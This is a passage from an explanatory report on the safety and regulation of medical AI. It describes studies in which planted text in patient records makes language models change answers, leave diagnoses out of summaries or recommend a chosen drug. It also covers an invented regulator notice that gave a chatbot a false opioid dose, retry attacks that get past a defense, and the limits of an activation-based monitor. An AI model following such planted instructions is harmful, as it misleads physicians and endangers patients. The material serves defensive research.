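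The separation in the first step keeps a false claim from being used as evidence for itself. When the researchers removed this step and checked the planted text against the whole record, the expert-consensus attack succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%. This result also suggests that the Doctronic chatbot would have done poorly at checking its own note.

### How much the defense helped

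The main test used 591 US medical licensing exam questions from the MedQA dataset. Sakib and colleagues added one passage at a time to the end of each case, and each passage argued for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Two of the eight kinds of attack gave the model instructions, and the other six used persuasion, such as an invented publication or a specialist's opinion. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that changed to the attacker's choice.

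| System | No defense | Best existing defense | New defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B alone | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents with Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents with Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B alone | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents with Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

Accuracy without an attack stayed within 0.4 percentage points of its original level. The extra checks cost about $2 per 1,000 records.

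The best existing defense, PromptArmor, uses a language model to find and remove injected text, but like other defenses, it works poorly on text that contains no command. PromptGuard 2, a program that detects injected text, stopped every attack that gave an instruction but had no effect on the six persuasive attacks. A version of Llama trained to resist injection was only slightly harder to attack in MDAgents, and the system's accuracy without an attack fell from 81.4% to 61.9%.

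On MedMisBench, the new defense reduced attack success to about 5% or less. It did less well on MPIB, where the planted text is in retrieved documents and models answer in their own words. For MDAgents with Qwen, the share of answers rated as moderately harmful or worse fell from 26.5% to 14.1%. This measure includes every harmful answer, so some of the remaining ones might have been harmful even without the planted text.

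### What can still get through

An attacker who can see the system's answers is much more likely to succeed. Sakib and colleagues had a language model rewrite the planted text up to five times, each time using the system's previous answer, and counted the attack as successful if any version worked. These attacks succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases with the defense and 54% to 84% without it. Anyone can retry this way with a public chatbot if the session allows it. Someone who plants text in a hospital record usually can't see what the hospital's software does with it, so the lower success rates for attacks without this feedback are more relevant there.

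The defense can also remove true information. MDAgents with Qwen answered 37% of the hardest MedMisBench questions correctly without help and 83% with a true note supporting the right answer. With the defense, its accuracy with the true note was only 52%. The model keeps only the judgments it can confirm, and it often can't confirm them on questions it would get wrong alone.

This is a serious drawback, because physicians consult specialists to learn what they don't already know. A hospital that used the defense on its records might lose a specialist's correct advice about a rare disease. Sakib and colleagues suggest giving the checking model access to trusted clinical sources, which could reduce such losses. A system could also show a rejected judgment to a physician instead of deleting it, though nobody has tested how physicians would respond.

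On cases without planted text, the defense changed only 0.2% of correct answers, but those cases came from exams and similar benchmarks. Real records contain years of assessments and plans by different clinicians, so the defense would probably have many more true judgments to check and more chances to remove one by mistake.

The defense treats all findings as true. If someone changes a potassium result from normal to dangerously high, the model checks everything else against the false value. Sakib and colleagues say that their defense does not cover this attack and that falsified values need to be checked at the source of the data.

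An outdated or invented finding causes the same problem. In the dizzy woman's case, the line "Takes lisinopril 20 mg daily" would count as a finding, because the labeling instructions include medications in the patient's history. The hallucinated "No black stools" would also count as one.

The instructions also suggest how the defense might have handled Doctronic's false opioid dose, although nobody has tried it. A claim about a drug's standard dose is a general medical claim, so it counts as a judgment. If the defense covered text in the chat, a model that knew the usual dose could reject the invented notice. But if a later note listed 30 mg of OxyContin as the patient's current medication, the same dose would count as a finding and the defense would not check it, so the defense would have to run before the dose entered the record.

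### Reading a model's internal state

Sakib and colleagues tested decisions, but planted text can also make a model leave a diagnosis out of a summary. Hauke and colleagues tested a monitor that looks for signs of this in the model's **activations**, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each fragment of text.

The monitor builds on two models that other researchers trained together. One describes the activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Hauke and colleagues used only the describing model. Another language model then checked the descriptions for signs of manipulation. It was not given the original record, so an instruction hidden there could not reach it directly.

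The researchers planted instructions in 50 hospital discharge summaries. In one attack, the instructions were to write a short, optimistic summary without listing any diagnoses. One manipulated summary gave only general reassurance, omitting a kidney cancer that the normal summary named. In the other attack, the instructions were to recommend nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, and present this as a neutral clinical judgment.

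Each attack came in two forms, a fake style guide in the middle of the document and a forged system instruction at the end. The forged instruction used the markers that normally separate a developer's instructions from other text. The table shows how many of the 50 cases the monitor flagged. For comparison, it also shows the same judging model's results from the written answers.

| What the planted text did | Gemma 3, activations | Gemma 3, answer | Llama 3.3, activations |
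|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed diagnoses, style guide | 49 | 2 | 49 |
| Suppressed diagnoses, forged instruction | 45 | 1 | 50 |
| Recommended a drug, style guide | 39 | 12 | 17 |
| Recommended a drug, forged instruction | 7 | 0 | 6 |

Two physicians also read a sample of Gemma's answers and flagged almost none of those with suppressed diagnoses. They did not see the original records, so the result does not show that physicians would miss the omissions if they compared the answers with the records. But a summary is meant to save physicians from reading the whole record, and these answers gave them little reason to check it.

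The monitor was poor at detecting manipulated drug recommendations. The forged instruction made Gemma recommend nifedipine in all 50 cases, but the monitor flagged only seven. With Llama, it flagged six, the same number as when there was no planted text. Nifedipine is a standard treatment, so the recommendation looked ordinary. The style guide was easier to detect, partly because Gemma often revealed the manipulation by citing an "institutional prescribing note" in its answer.

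The descriptions also may not accurately reflect the model's internal state. Hauke and colleagues acknowledge that the describing model may add information of its own to what the activations contain. The low number of false alarms for Gemma makes it unlikely that the describing model invented most of the signs of manipulation, but it does not establish that each description is accurate, because a warning could be correct even if its explanation was wrong.

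The test also does not show whether the monitor would wrongly flag an honest, reassuring summary of a healthy person's checkup. The normal cases came from hospital patients, who usually have diagnoses to report, while the attack produced a cheerful summary without any. The judging model might do worse with unfamiliar attacks, because its instructions described the types of manipulation being tested.

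The monitor could help by sending suspicious summaries to a physician for review. However, it needs access to the model's activations, which a hospital using a commercial chatbot normally doesn't have, so the developer would have to run it. It also takes much more computation than ordinary detectors because it produces a description for every fragment of the answer.

### Marking where a claim came from

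Neither study tested whether readers or models would make better decisions if each claim in a note were labeled with its source. Such labels could have shown that the OxyContin dose came from the user's notice and the dizzy woman's lisinopril from an old medication list.

There is some evidence that unlabeled claims spread. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, sampled 300 hospital stays and had a language model add an unsupported diagnosis, worded as a possibility, to notes in the records. Another model then summarized each stay. In their main test, the added diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not. The summaries almost always still presented it as a possibility, and standard measures of summary quality did not detect the change.

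A clinician reviewed 24 of the cases and judged the added diagnosis unsupported in 14. Seven of those 14 diagnoses reached the summary, and the clinician thought five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. The numbers are small, but they support the concern that an error in one AI-written note can mislead the next model. Liu and colleagues call for monitoring AI-generated content in records and taking it into account when AI reads them later, but they do not specifically propose labeling each claim.

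In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) recommend that systems show, where possible, which data support an output. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicine leaflets, they consider linking each answer to a passage in the leaflet. They warn that this does not guarantee a correct answer and that users may ignore the links if checking them is tedious.

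The safer design shows only highlighted passages from the leaflet, so the model can't invent text. Planted text could still make the model leave out a passage about who should not take the drug. The reader would see only genuine text, with no sign that a passage was missing.

Labels also work only if the source is sound. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026), which proposes a way to link statements in statistical reports to an evidence record, warns that a report can still mislead if someone has manipulated that record. The label "notice supplied by user" would make a physician suspicious, but "hospital laboratory" would make a falsified potassium result look more reliable.

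### Checking doses and other values outside the model

*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) proposes checking prescriptions, including doses, against a drug knowledge base with traceable sources. Doctronic says its Utah system already makes a similar check.

Giving the model the right information is not enough. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a model that noted a drug's withdrawal in its search results but recommended the drug anyway. The question was multiple-choice, which may have encouraged the model to pick the drug that fitted the condition. The proposed remedy is a separate auditing agent that reports a banned drug to the agent giving the advice. A check that can block the recommendation would be safer than one that only adds a warning, because the model might ignore the warning too.

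The database also has to check whether the dose is right for the particular patient. A check that only confirms the dose exists would accept 30 mg of OxyContin, because that dose is right for some people. The software would need to check whether this patient was used to opioids, and a false medication history could make the result wrong.

Kearns proposes a similar separation for test results. After the model finished, software would write the value from a trusted tool into the report, replacing anything the model had put there. It would also compare the model's statements with the tool's results and flag disagreements for review. A false note could still change the model's text, but the report would keep the correct value. This protects only values that the tool reports correctly.

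*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a program that checks the numbers, times and logical relationships in a generated summary against the patient's record. It uses fixed rules instead of a language model, so planted text can't change how it checks. But its rules cover rare and specialized areas less well, and it would approve a false dose that was already in the record.

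### Keeping a user's claims out of the assessment

A developer can also limit the text the model receives when it writes its conclusion. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a chatbot that summarizes a patient's symptoms, gets a diagnosis from a database or a doctor, and explains it to the patient. Removing the patient's original message before the model writes the explanation would keep instructions in that message from directly changing the explanation. The symptom summary could still contain those instructions, so a stricter version removes the summary too, but then the explanation can't address anything the patient said.

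Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest limiting the symptom summary to a structured form without free text. The form might have fields for dizziness, its duration and black stools, but no field for a notice about the standard dose of OxyContin. They expect this to prevent prompt injection through the summary while preserving most of the chatbot's usefulness, provided that symptoms fit a rigid format.

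A patient's symptoms don't always fit a form's fields. A form without a field for onset, for example, would omit the sudden start of the headache in the Oxford trial. A patient could also enter a false symptom or an old medication in the correct field. A form can exclude a patient's claims about standard doses, but it can't determine whether what the patient says about their own body is true, and an assessment has to use that information.

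## Physician review in Utah's AI prescribing trials

In its trials of AI prescribing, Utah relies on physicians to check the AI's assessments, at first in every case and later in only a sample. The trials take place in a **regulatory sandbox**, in which a state suspends some rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. Utah's legislature created the program in 2024, and the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs it.

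### What the agreement allows

Doctronic and Utah signed their agreement in October 2025 and announced the pilot in January 2026. The agreement, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published, lets the AI renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. The drug must be on a list of about 190 that includes statins, blood-pressure pills, antidepressants and birth control but no controlled substances. The AI may not start a treatment or change a dose.

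In exchange, the state agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or against a physician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies.

A renewal takes four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. Software looks the patient up in Surescripts, a national network with records of dispensed drugs. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.
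3. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. The AI recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician.

Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the physician who first prescribed the drug gets no alert, although the refill appears in Surescripts. The reviewer has therefore probably never treated the patient.

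### Which phase the pilot is in

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Utah's pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The Utah Department of Commerce confirmed in April that physicians reviewed every renewal first, and Origo reported in October that full review continued. Some press reports, however, described the later phases as if they had already begun. On 8 January, Medical Economics (2026) reported that the AI could approve some renewals "without a physician signing off". In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Utah's AI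 prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the AI renewed prescriptions without a doctor.

Reports also differ on how many cases physicians must review first. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* puts the number at 250 prescriptions per drug class. The signed agreement requires only 250 patients in total. The list has at least nine classes, so 250 reviews for each would total more than 2,000. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, there are fewer than 1.5 patients per drug. Some patients renew several drugs, but common drugs probably account for most requests, so a rarely used drug could enter phase two before a physician had reviewed any renewals of it.

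The press accounts don't give the number of patients who have used the service. The pilot may not have reached 250 patients, or the state may have kept full review for longer than the agreement requires. The 12-month term began in October 2025, and the state can extend it once by up to a year. In early November, HealthDay (2026) reported that the state had kept the program, but the article did not mention an extension.

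### The first five months of data

In May the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report its main figures, and Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes part of it. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended cases.

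Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages give these approximate numbers:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Passed to a physician | Physician agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| Passed to a physician | Physician considered this too cautious | 87 |

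The 91% is a better measure of agreement than the 97%. A second physician looked only at cases where the first had doubts, so the second review could only raise the figure. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 approved renewals, they would probably have questioned some.

Not every disagreement means that the AI was wrong. In slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah says, without giving figures, that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. In its own analysis, Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases from none to "minor-to-moderate", according to a status update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

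Doctronic's *Prescription refills*, a page that promotes the Utah program, cites a higher figure, the 99.2% agreement on treatment plans in the company's urgent-care study. That study did not test renewals, and both of Doctronic's chief executives are among its authors. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of visits, so in at least 18% the plans counted as matching even though the diagnoses differed. This can be reasonable, because different viral infections often need the same care, but it suggests that the standard for a match was fairly loose.

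The 99.2% and 91% figures measure different tasks, so the drop doesn't mean that the AI got worse. The 91% is more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust the AI with a renewal.

### What 250 reviews can establish

Suppose that physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The AI could still make serious errors that are too rare to have appeared yet. If it makes one in a share *p* of renewals, the chance of seeing none in 250 is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

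(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

A common shortcut, the "rule of three", divides 3 by the number of reviews. Here it gives 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, 20,000 renewals would include 240 serious errors. The true number could be zero, but 250 reviews are too few to rule out 240. More reviews lower the bound:

| Reviews with no serious error | Upper bound on error rate | Possible errors in 20,000 renewals |
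|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 240 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 48 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

The second row corresponds to phases one and two combined, if each patient renews one drug. Phase two would therefore add a lot of evidence, but physicians would find any error only after the prescription had gone out.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they noticed only half, the rate of serious errors could be 2.4%, or 480 in 20,000 renewals, even if reviewers found none in 250 reviews.

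It also assumes that later renewals resemble the ones physicians reviewed. They may not. Doctronic hopes to add drugs to the list, and its co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state has said it is in no hurry to make the AI less cautious. If Doctronic does make it less cautious, the earlier reviews will be weaker evidence about the new version.

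In phase three, physicians could easily miss rare errors. If 20 of 20,000 renewals contained a serious error, a random 5% sample would include none of the 20 about 36% of the time, and a 10% sample about 12% of the time. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that review in such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

Ordinary renewals contain errors too, so an AI with a low error rate could still be an improvement. However, the agreement doesn't provide for a comparison group of patients who renew their prescriptions in the usual way.

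### When the physician and the AI are both wrong

The reviewing physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If that information is false or incomplete, the physician and the AI can agree and both be wrong.

Suppose a patient takes apixaban, an anti-clotting drug on the list, and also buys ibuprofen at a supermarket. Taking them together increases the risk of bleeding. Surescripts would not normally show the ibuprofen, so the AI would have to learn about it from the patient. If the patient forgets to mention it, the AI may recommend renewal and the physician may approve, which would count as agreement in the pilot's data.

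A patient may also lie. The ban on controlled substances removes one strong motive, but a patient who wants to avoid an appointment could claim that a recent blood test was normal. Most of the first 250 patients are probably honest, so the state can learn little from their cases about how the system handles false statements like those Mindgard gave the public chatbot. To measure this risk, the state would need to insert cases with false information and check whether the AI or the reviewers detected it.

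The Utah physicians may also agree with the AI because they defer to it. They review decisions it has already made, and in the Pakistani trial, wrong advice from a language model substantially lowered physicians' scores. The Utah physicians did sometimes disagree, questioning 9% of the recommended renewals and considering 31% of the escalations too cautious. But they review cases for Doctronic, which benefits when its AI looks reliable and can renew more prescriptions. The state's independent evaluation could test for deference by having physicians decide some cases before they see the AI's recommendation.

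### The licensing board's call for suspension

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

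The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every refill. It also pointed out that the board's role is advisory and objected that the letter had not come out of a public meeting. Having a physician review every refill was a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it does not resolve the board's concern about the later phases, when patients would get drugs before a physician had looked at their case.

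Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) responded to some of the medical criticism. The office acknowledged that Surescripts lacks much of the information in a full medical record, such as laboratory results, blood-pressure readings and notes that a clinician has stopped a drug. It also conceded that this information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers.

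Even so, the office recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth visit, and that it record why any patients decline. It argued that many ordinary renewals also rely on limited information. Utah pharmacists, for example, can already give emergency refills of some drugs without a prescriber's approval. Requiring records or a visit would also exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. This is a serious argument, because going without a needed drug can also be dangerous.

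The office's other argument, that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, is weaker. The same memo describes laboratory results as relevant to metformin and statins, which are on the list, and proposes a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug also on the list.

The office proposed stricter checks for several other drugs. Before each renewal of apixaban or two other drugs that prevent clots, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, including black stools, and recent use of painkillers like ibuprofen. A "yes" to any question would send the case to a physician. Nobody asked the dizzy woman in the invented case these questions, and this proposal would not require them for her either, because lisinopril is not one of the three drugs.

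Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In the memo, the office also proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot.

HealthDay reports that the state eventually dropped two drugs from the list but does not name them. One is probably flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, because the memo proposed removing it along with similar drugs. The state's undated slides mention only one removal.

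The dispute has since become less hostile. Zach Boyd, director of the state's AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that his office had set up a working group with the board. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

### The October pilots

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more health pilots, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes:

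- August AI will renew existing prescriptions for adults with stable long-term conditions, much as Doctronic does. It also screens for gaps in treatment and suicide risk.
- Expect Fitness will write exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, such as incontinence. Physical therapists will review the plans in the first phase.
- Nolla Health will prescribe treatments for mild to moderate acne, including to patients who have never had them before.

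Nolla's pilot gives the AI the most new authority because it can prescribe a drug that no clinician has already chosen. The patient scans their face and enters a medical history. The software then scores the acne and picks one of eight topical medicines. Each prescription carries a clinician's name, though no clinician wrote it.

Physician review has three stages, according to HealthDay:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out. Holland & Knight's account says that two physicians do.
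2. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends prescriptions directly to the pharmacy and a physician reviews all of them weekly.
3. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

Nolla can advance only if reviewers agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions and the AI misses no "hard stops", which are cases it must refer to a physician because the patient does not qualify for the drug. Doctronic's agreement is less strict. It lists how often reviewers agree with the AI as something to measure but sets no minimum.

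Whether a trial meets the 95% condition depends on how the state counts agreement. Doctronic's renewals would fail if only the first physician's opinion counted (91%) but pass if either physician's approval were enough (97%). If two physicians review each of Nolla's first prescriptions, the state will need to decide what happens when they disagree.

The hard-stop condition may depend on very few cases. If only 10 of the first 100 patients had a reason not to get the drug and the AI caught all 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26% (the 95% upper bound). The state could get better evidence by adding test cases with known hard stops.

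Less evidence may be acceptable for acne creams than for drugs that prevent blood clots. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that the creams' most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. If so, a weekly review will often catch a mistake before it does much harm.

Nolla also met with the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. This makes Nolla's reviews more independent than Doctronic's, whose published results come from the company's own physicians.

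## US rules on software that gives medical advice

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Software can count as a device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the maker may then need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software, provided that a professional can check its advice.

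### The four criteria

The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, quotes its four criteria. Software must meet all of them:

1. It is not for acquiring, processing or analyzing medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment that measures the body.
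2. It is for displaying, analyzing or printing medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It is for supporting or giving recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is for enabling that professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they are not meant to "rely primarily" on them when deciding about a patient.

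The first two criteria concern the type of data the software uses. A single blood-pressure reading counts as medical information, but a continuous glucose monitor produces a pattern, so software that analyzes its readings is a device.

The fourth criterion, the most important for language models, concerns the maker's intent rather than how professionals actually use the software. Software could apparently qualify even if most physicians accepted its advice without reviewing it, provided the maker had designed and labeled the software for review.

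The FDA recommends that makers explain which information the software needs, how they developed and validated it, and what is missing or unexpected in a patient's data. In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its maker discloses its purpose, its summary performance and its training on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA still considers it a device, because a physician can't see which inputs it used, whether the training data resemble their own patients, or what most influenced the recommendation.

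A product built on a general language model would have difficulty meeting this standard. Its maker may not know what text the model was trained on, and the model's explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. In *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, Evans and Ossorio (2018) asked whether such software can give explanations that a doctor understands. But the FDA's recommendations are not binding, and makers may enable review in other ways. It is unsettled whether links to the supporting papers would be enough.

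### What the FDA relaxed in January 2026

The FDA had published an earlier interpretation in 2022. It revised this on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction on 29 January.

| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails criterion 3, so the software is a device | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies |
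| Urgent decisions | Fail criterion 3 | Fail criterion 4 |
| Automation bias | A reason to exclude single answers and urgent decisions under criterion 3 | A reason to ask, under criterion 4, whether the professional can really review the advice |

The main change concerns software that makes a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, software that named one antibiotic was a device, while software that listed several could be exempt. The FDA now gives a program that recommends a specific antibiotic as an example of software for which it would not enforce its device rules. The FDA could reverse this enforcement choice without a new law.

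The new condition is also harder to apply than it looks, because someone has to decide that only one option is appropriate. The FDA would allow a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". In the invented case of the dizzy woman, the software might have classified bleeding as improbable only because nobody had asked about it.

The FDA did not relax its position on urgent decisions. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack or stroke may escape enforcement, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours may not. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also still counts as a medical device. The FDA reasons that professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis of urgent advice. It adds that automation bias, which increases under time pressure, can lead people to follow wrong advice or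 to miss a problem the software did not mention.

Critics had faulted the 2022 guidance for imposing limits that arguably had no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024) asked what evidence the agency had reviewed on automation bias and whether it had any reports of harm to patients. These were fair questions at the time, and the trial in Pakistan has since provided some of the evidence, though from written cases rather than injured patients.

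The FDA made the 2026 revision without inviting public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the agency wanted to "get out of the way" of tools that doctors find useful (Mondaq, *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health*, 2026).

### A SOAP summary sent to a physician

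Applying the criteria to particular AI products takes some judgment, because the FDA's examples do not include a chatbot that writes SOAP notes. The note about the dizzy woman would probably meet the first two criteria, since it uses her record, her symptoms and a few separate blood-pressure readings.

The FDA accepts summaries of patient data under the third criterion, but the plan to "halve lisinopril to 10 mg daily" is a specific treatment recommendation. The new enforcement policy probably would not cover it, because other options, such as a blood test, were also reasonable. A version that listed several possible causes and next steps would be more likely to qualify for the exemption.

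The note also might not meet the fourth criterion, because it presents the lisinopril from an old medication list as something the patient said. Following the FDA's advice to show missing or unexpected data could have helped, for example by showing the physician that nobody had asked about bleeding.

False input probably would not change the product's legal status. The FDA expects medical information to come from well-understood and accepted sources, and an invented regulator is not one. But the exemption depends on the software's intended purpose, and Doctronic did not intend its chatbot to accept Mindgard's made-up notice. A product could therefore meet the exemption's criteria and still be vulnerable to this attack.

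### A consumer chatbot

A chatbot that advises patients cannot use this exemption. According to the FDA, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Under separate policies, the agency chooses not to enforce the rules for some lower-risk software.

That leaves the status of ChatGPT Health unsettled. OpenAI says the product is not for diagnosis or treatment, and a company's statement about intended use matters in device law, but people ask ChatGPT Health whether to go to hospital, and it answers them. After the FDA opened its consultation on generative AI in August, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used the technology "in a regulated way".

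The FDA is considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes a chatbot's advice less directive, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The test of ChatGPT Health gives a reason to doubt that it does. The product told a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, which needs emergency care, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, so the referral itself was dangerous advice.

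### An ambient scribe

Ambient scribes may fall under other exemptions. An FDA summary of the Cures Act lists exemptions for administrative support software and for electronic patient record software that is not intended to interpret or analyze the records. A scribe that only writes down what the physician and patient said can reasonably be considered record-keeping software.

The claim is weaker if the scribe suggests a diagnosis that the physician never mentioned, because it would then be giving a recommendation and would need to meet the four criteria. A scribe that analyzed the patient's voice for signs of disease would probably fail the first criterion, since the FDA treats software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough as a device.

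Hallucinations do not fit this scheme well. The false aspirin instruction in the Davis pilot would look to a reader like a treatment recommendation, but the vendor did not intend the scribe to make one, so the error probably would not make the scribe a device.

### The FDA's discussion paper and state pilots

The FDA's website still listed the January guidance as final in early September. On 18 August the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces new text or images. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper rates risk on two scales: how strongly the software directs an action or takes it by itself, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

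Covington points out that the paper leaves open the threshold question of which generative AI functions are devices. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that introduces the paper, says the paper is not guidance and does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments.

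The FDA takes no position on state prescribing pilots in either the January guidance or its introduction to the discussion paper. Utah can waive its own licensing rules for Doctronic, but not federal device law. According to Mondaq, the August paper uses prescribing as an example of a fully autonomous function. As long as a physician reviews every renewal first, Doctronic can at least argue that its AI supports a professional's decision. That argument is much weaker if prescriptions go out before anyone has reviewed them.

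### California's two laws

California regulates how AI presents itself to patients, which the federal criteria do not address. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, contains two main rules:

- California already bans people without a license from using certain titles, letters and phrases that imply they have one. Licensing boards can now enforce those bans against anyone who develops or deploys an AI product that uses such terms in its advertising or functionality.
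- An AI product may not use a term that implies that a licensed human is providing its care, advice, reports or assessments.

Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and the profession's licensing board can seek a court order to stop it. Earlier law explicitly covered only individuals and corporations that misrepresented themselves, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025).

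The law would clearly apply to a chatbot that signed its answers "Dr. Lee, MD". It is less clear how the law applies to a product called an "AI doctor", since the name discloses that the product is not a person but includes a protected-sounding title. The law also covers only terms, letters and phrases, and a SOAP note can look like a physician's work without containing any of them.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) covers messages about a patient's health that clinics, hospitals and physicians' offices generate with AI. Each message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a human. The disclaimer must appear at the top of a letter or email, throughout an online chat or video, and at the start and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt, as are those that a licensed provider has "read and reviewed".

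This exemption makes sense if the provider has checked the message properly, but the law does not define "review". If a physician skims a draft and presses "send", the patient may have no way to tell that AI wrote it. The law also does not apply to companies that offer chatbots directly to the public, unless they are clinics or other covered providers.

State agencies can use their existing powers against hospitals and clinics that break the law, and the medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians. In December 2024, the boards had not yet set up a way to report complaints but expected to, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024). Enforcement of AB 489 was also at an early stage a year later. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists a newsletter article and work on an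 enforcement code as the board's next tasks.

### Arguments for lighter and stricter rules

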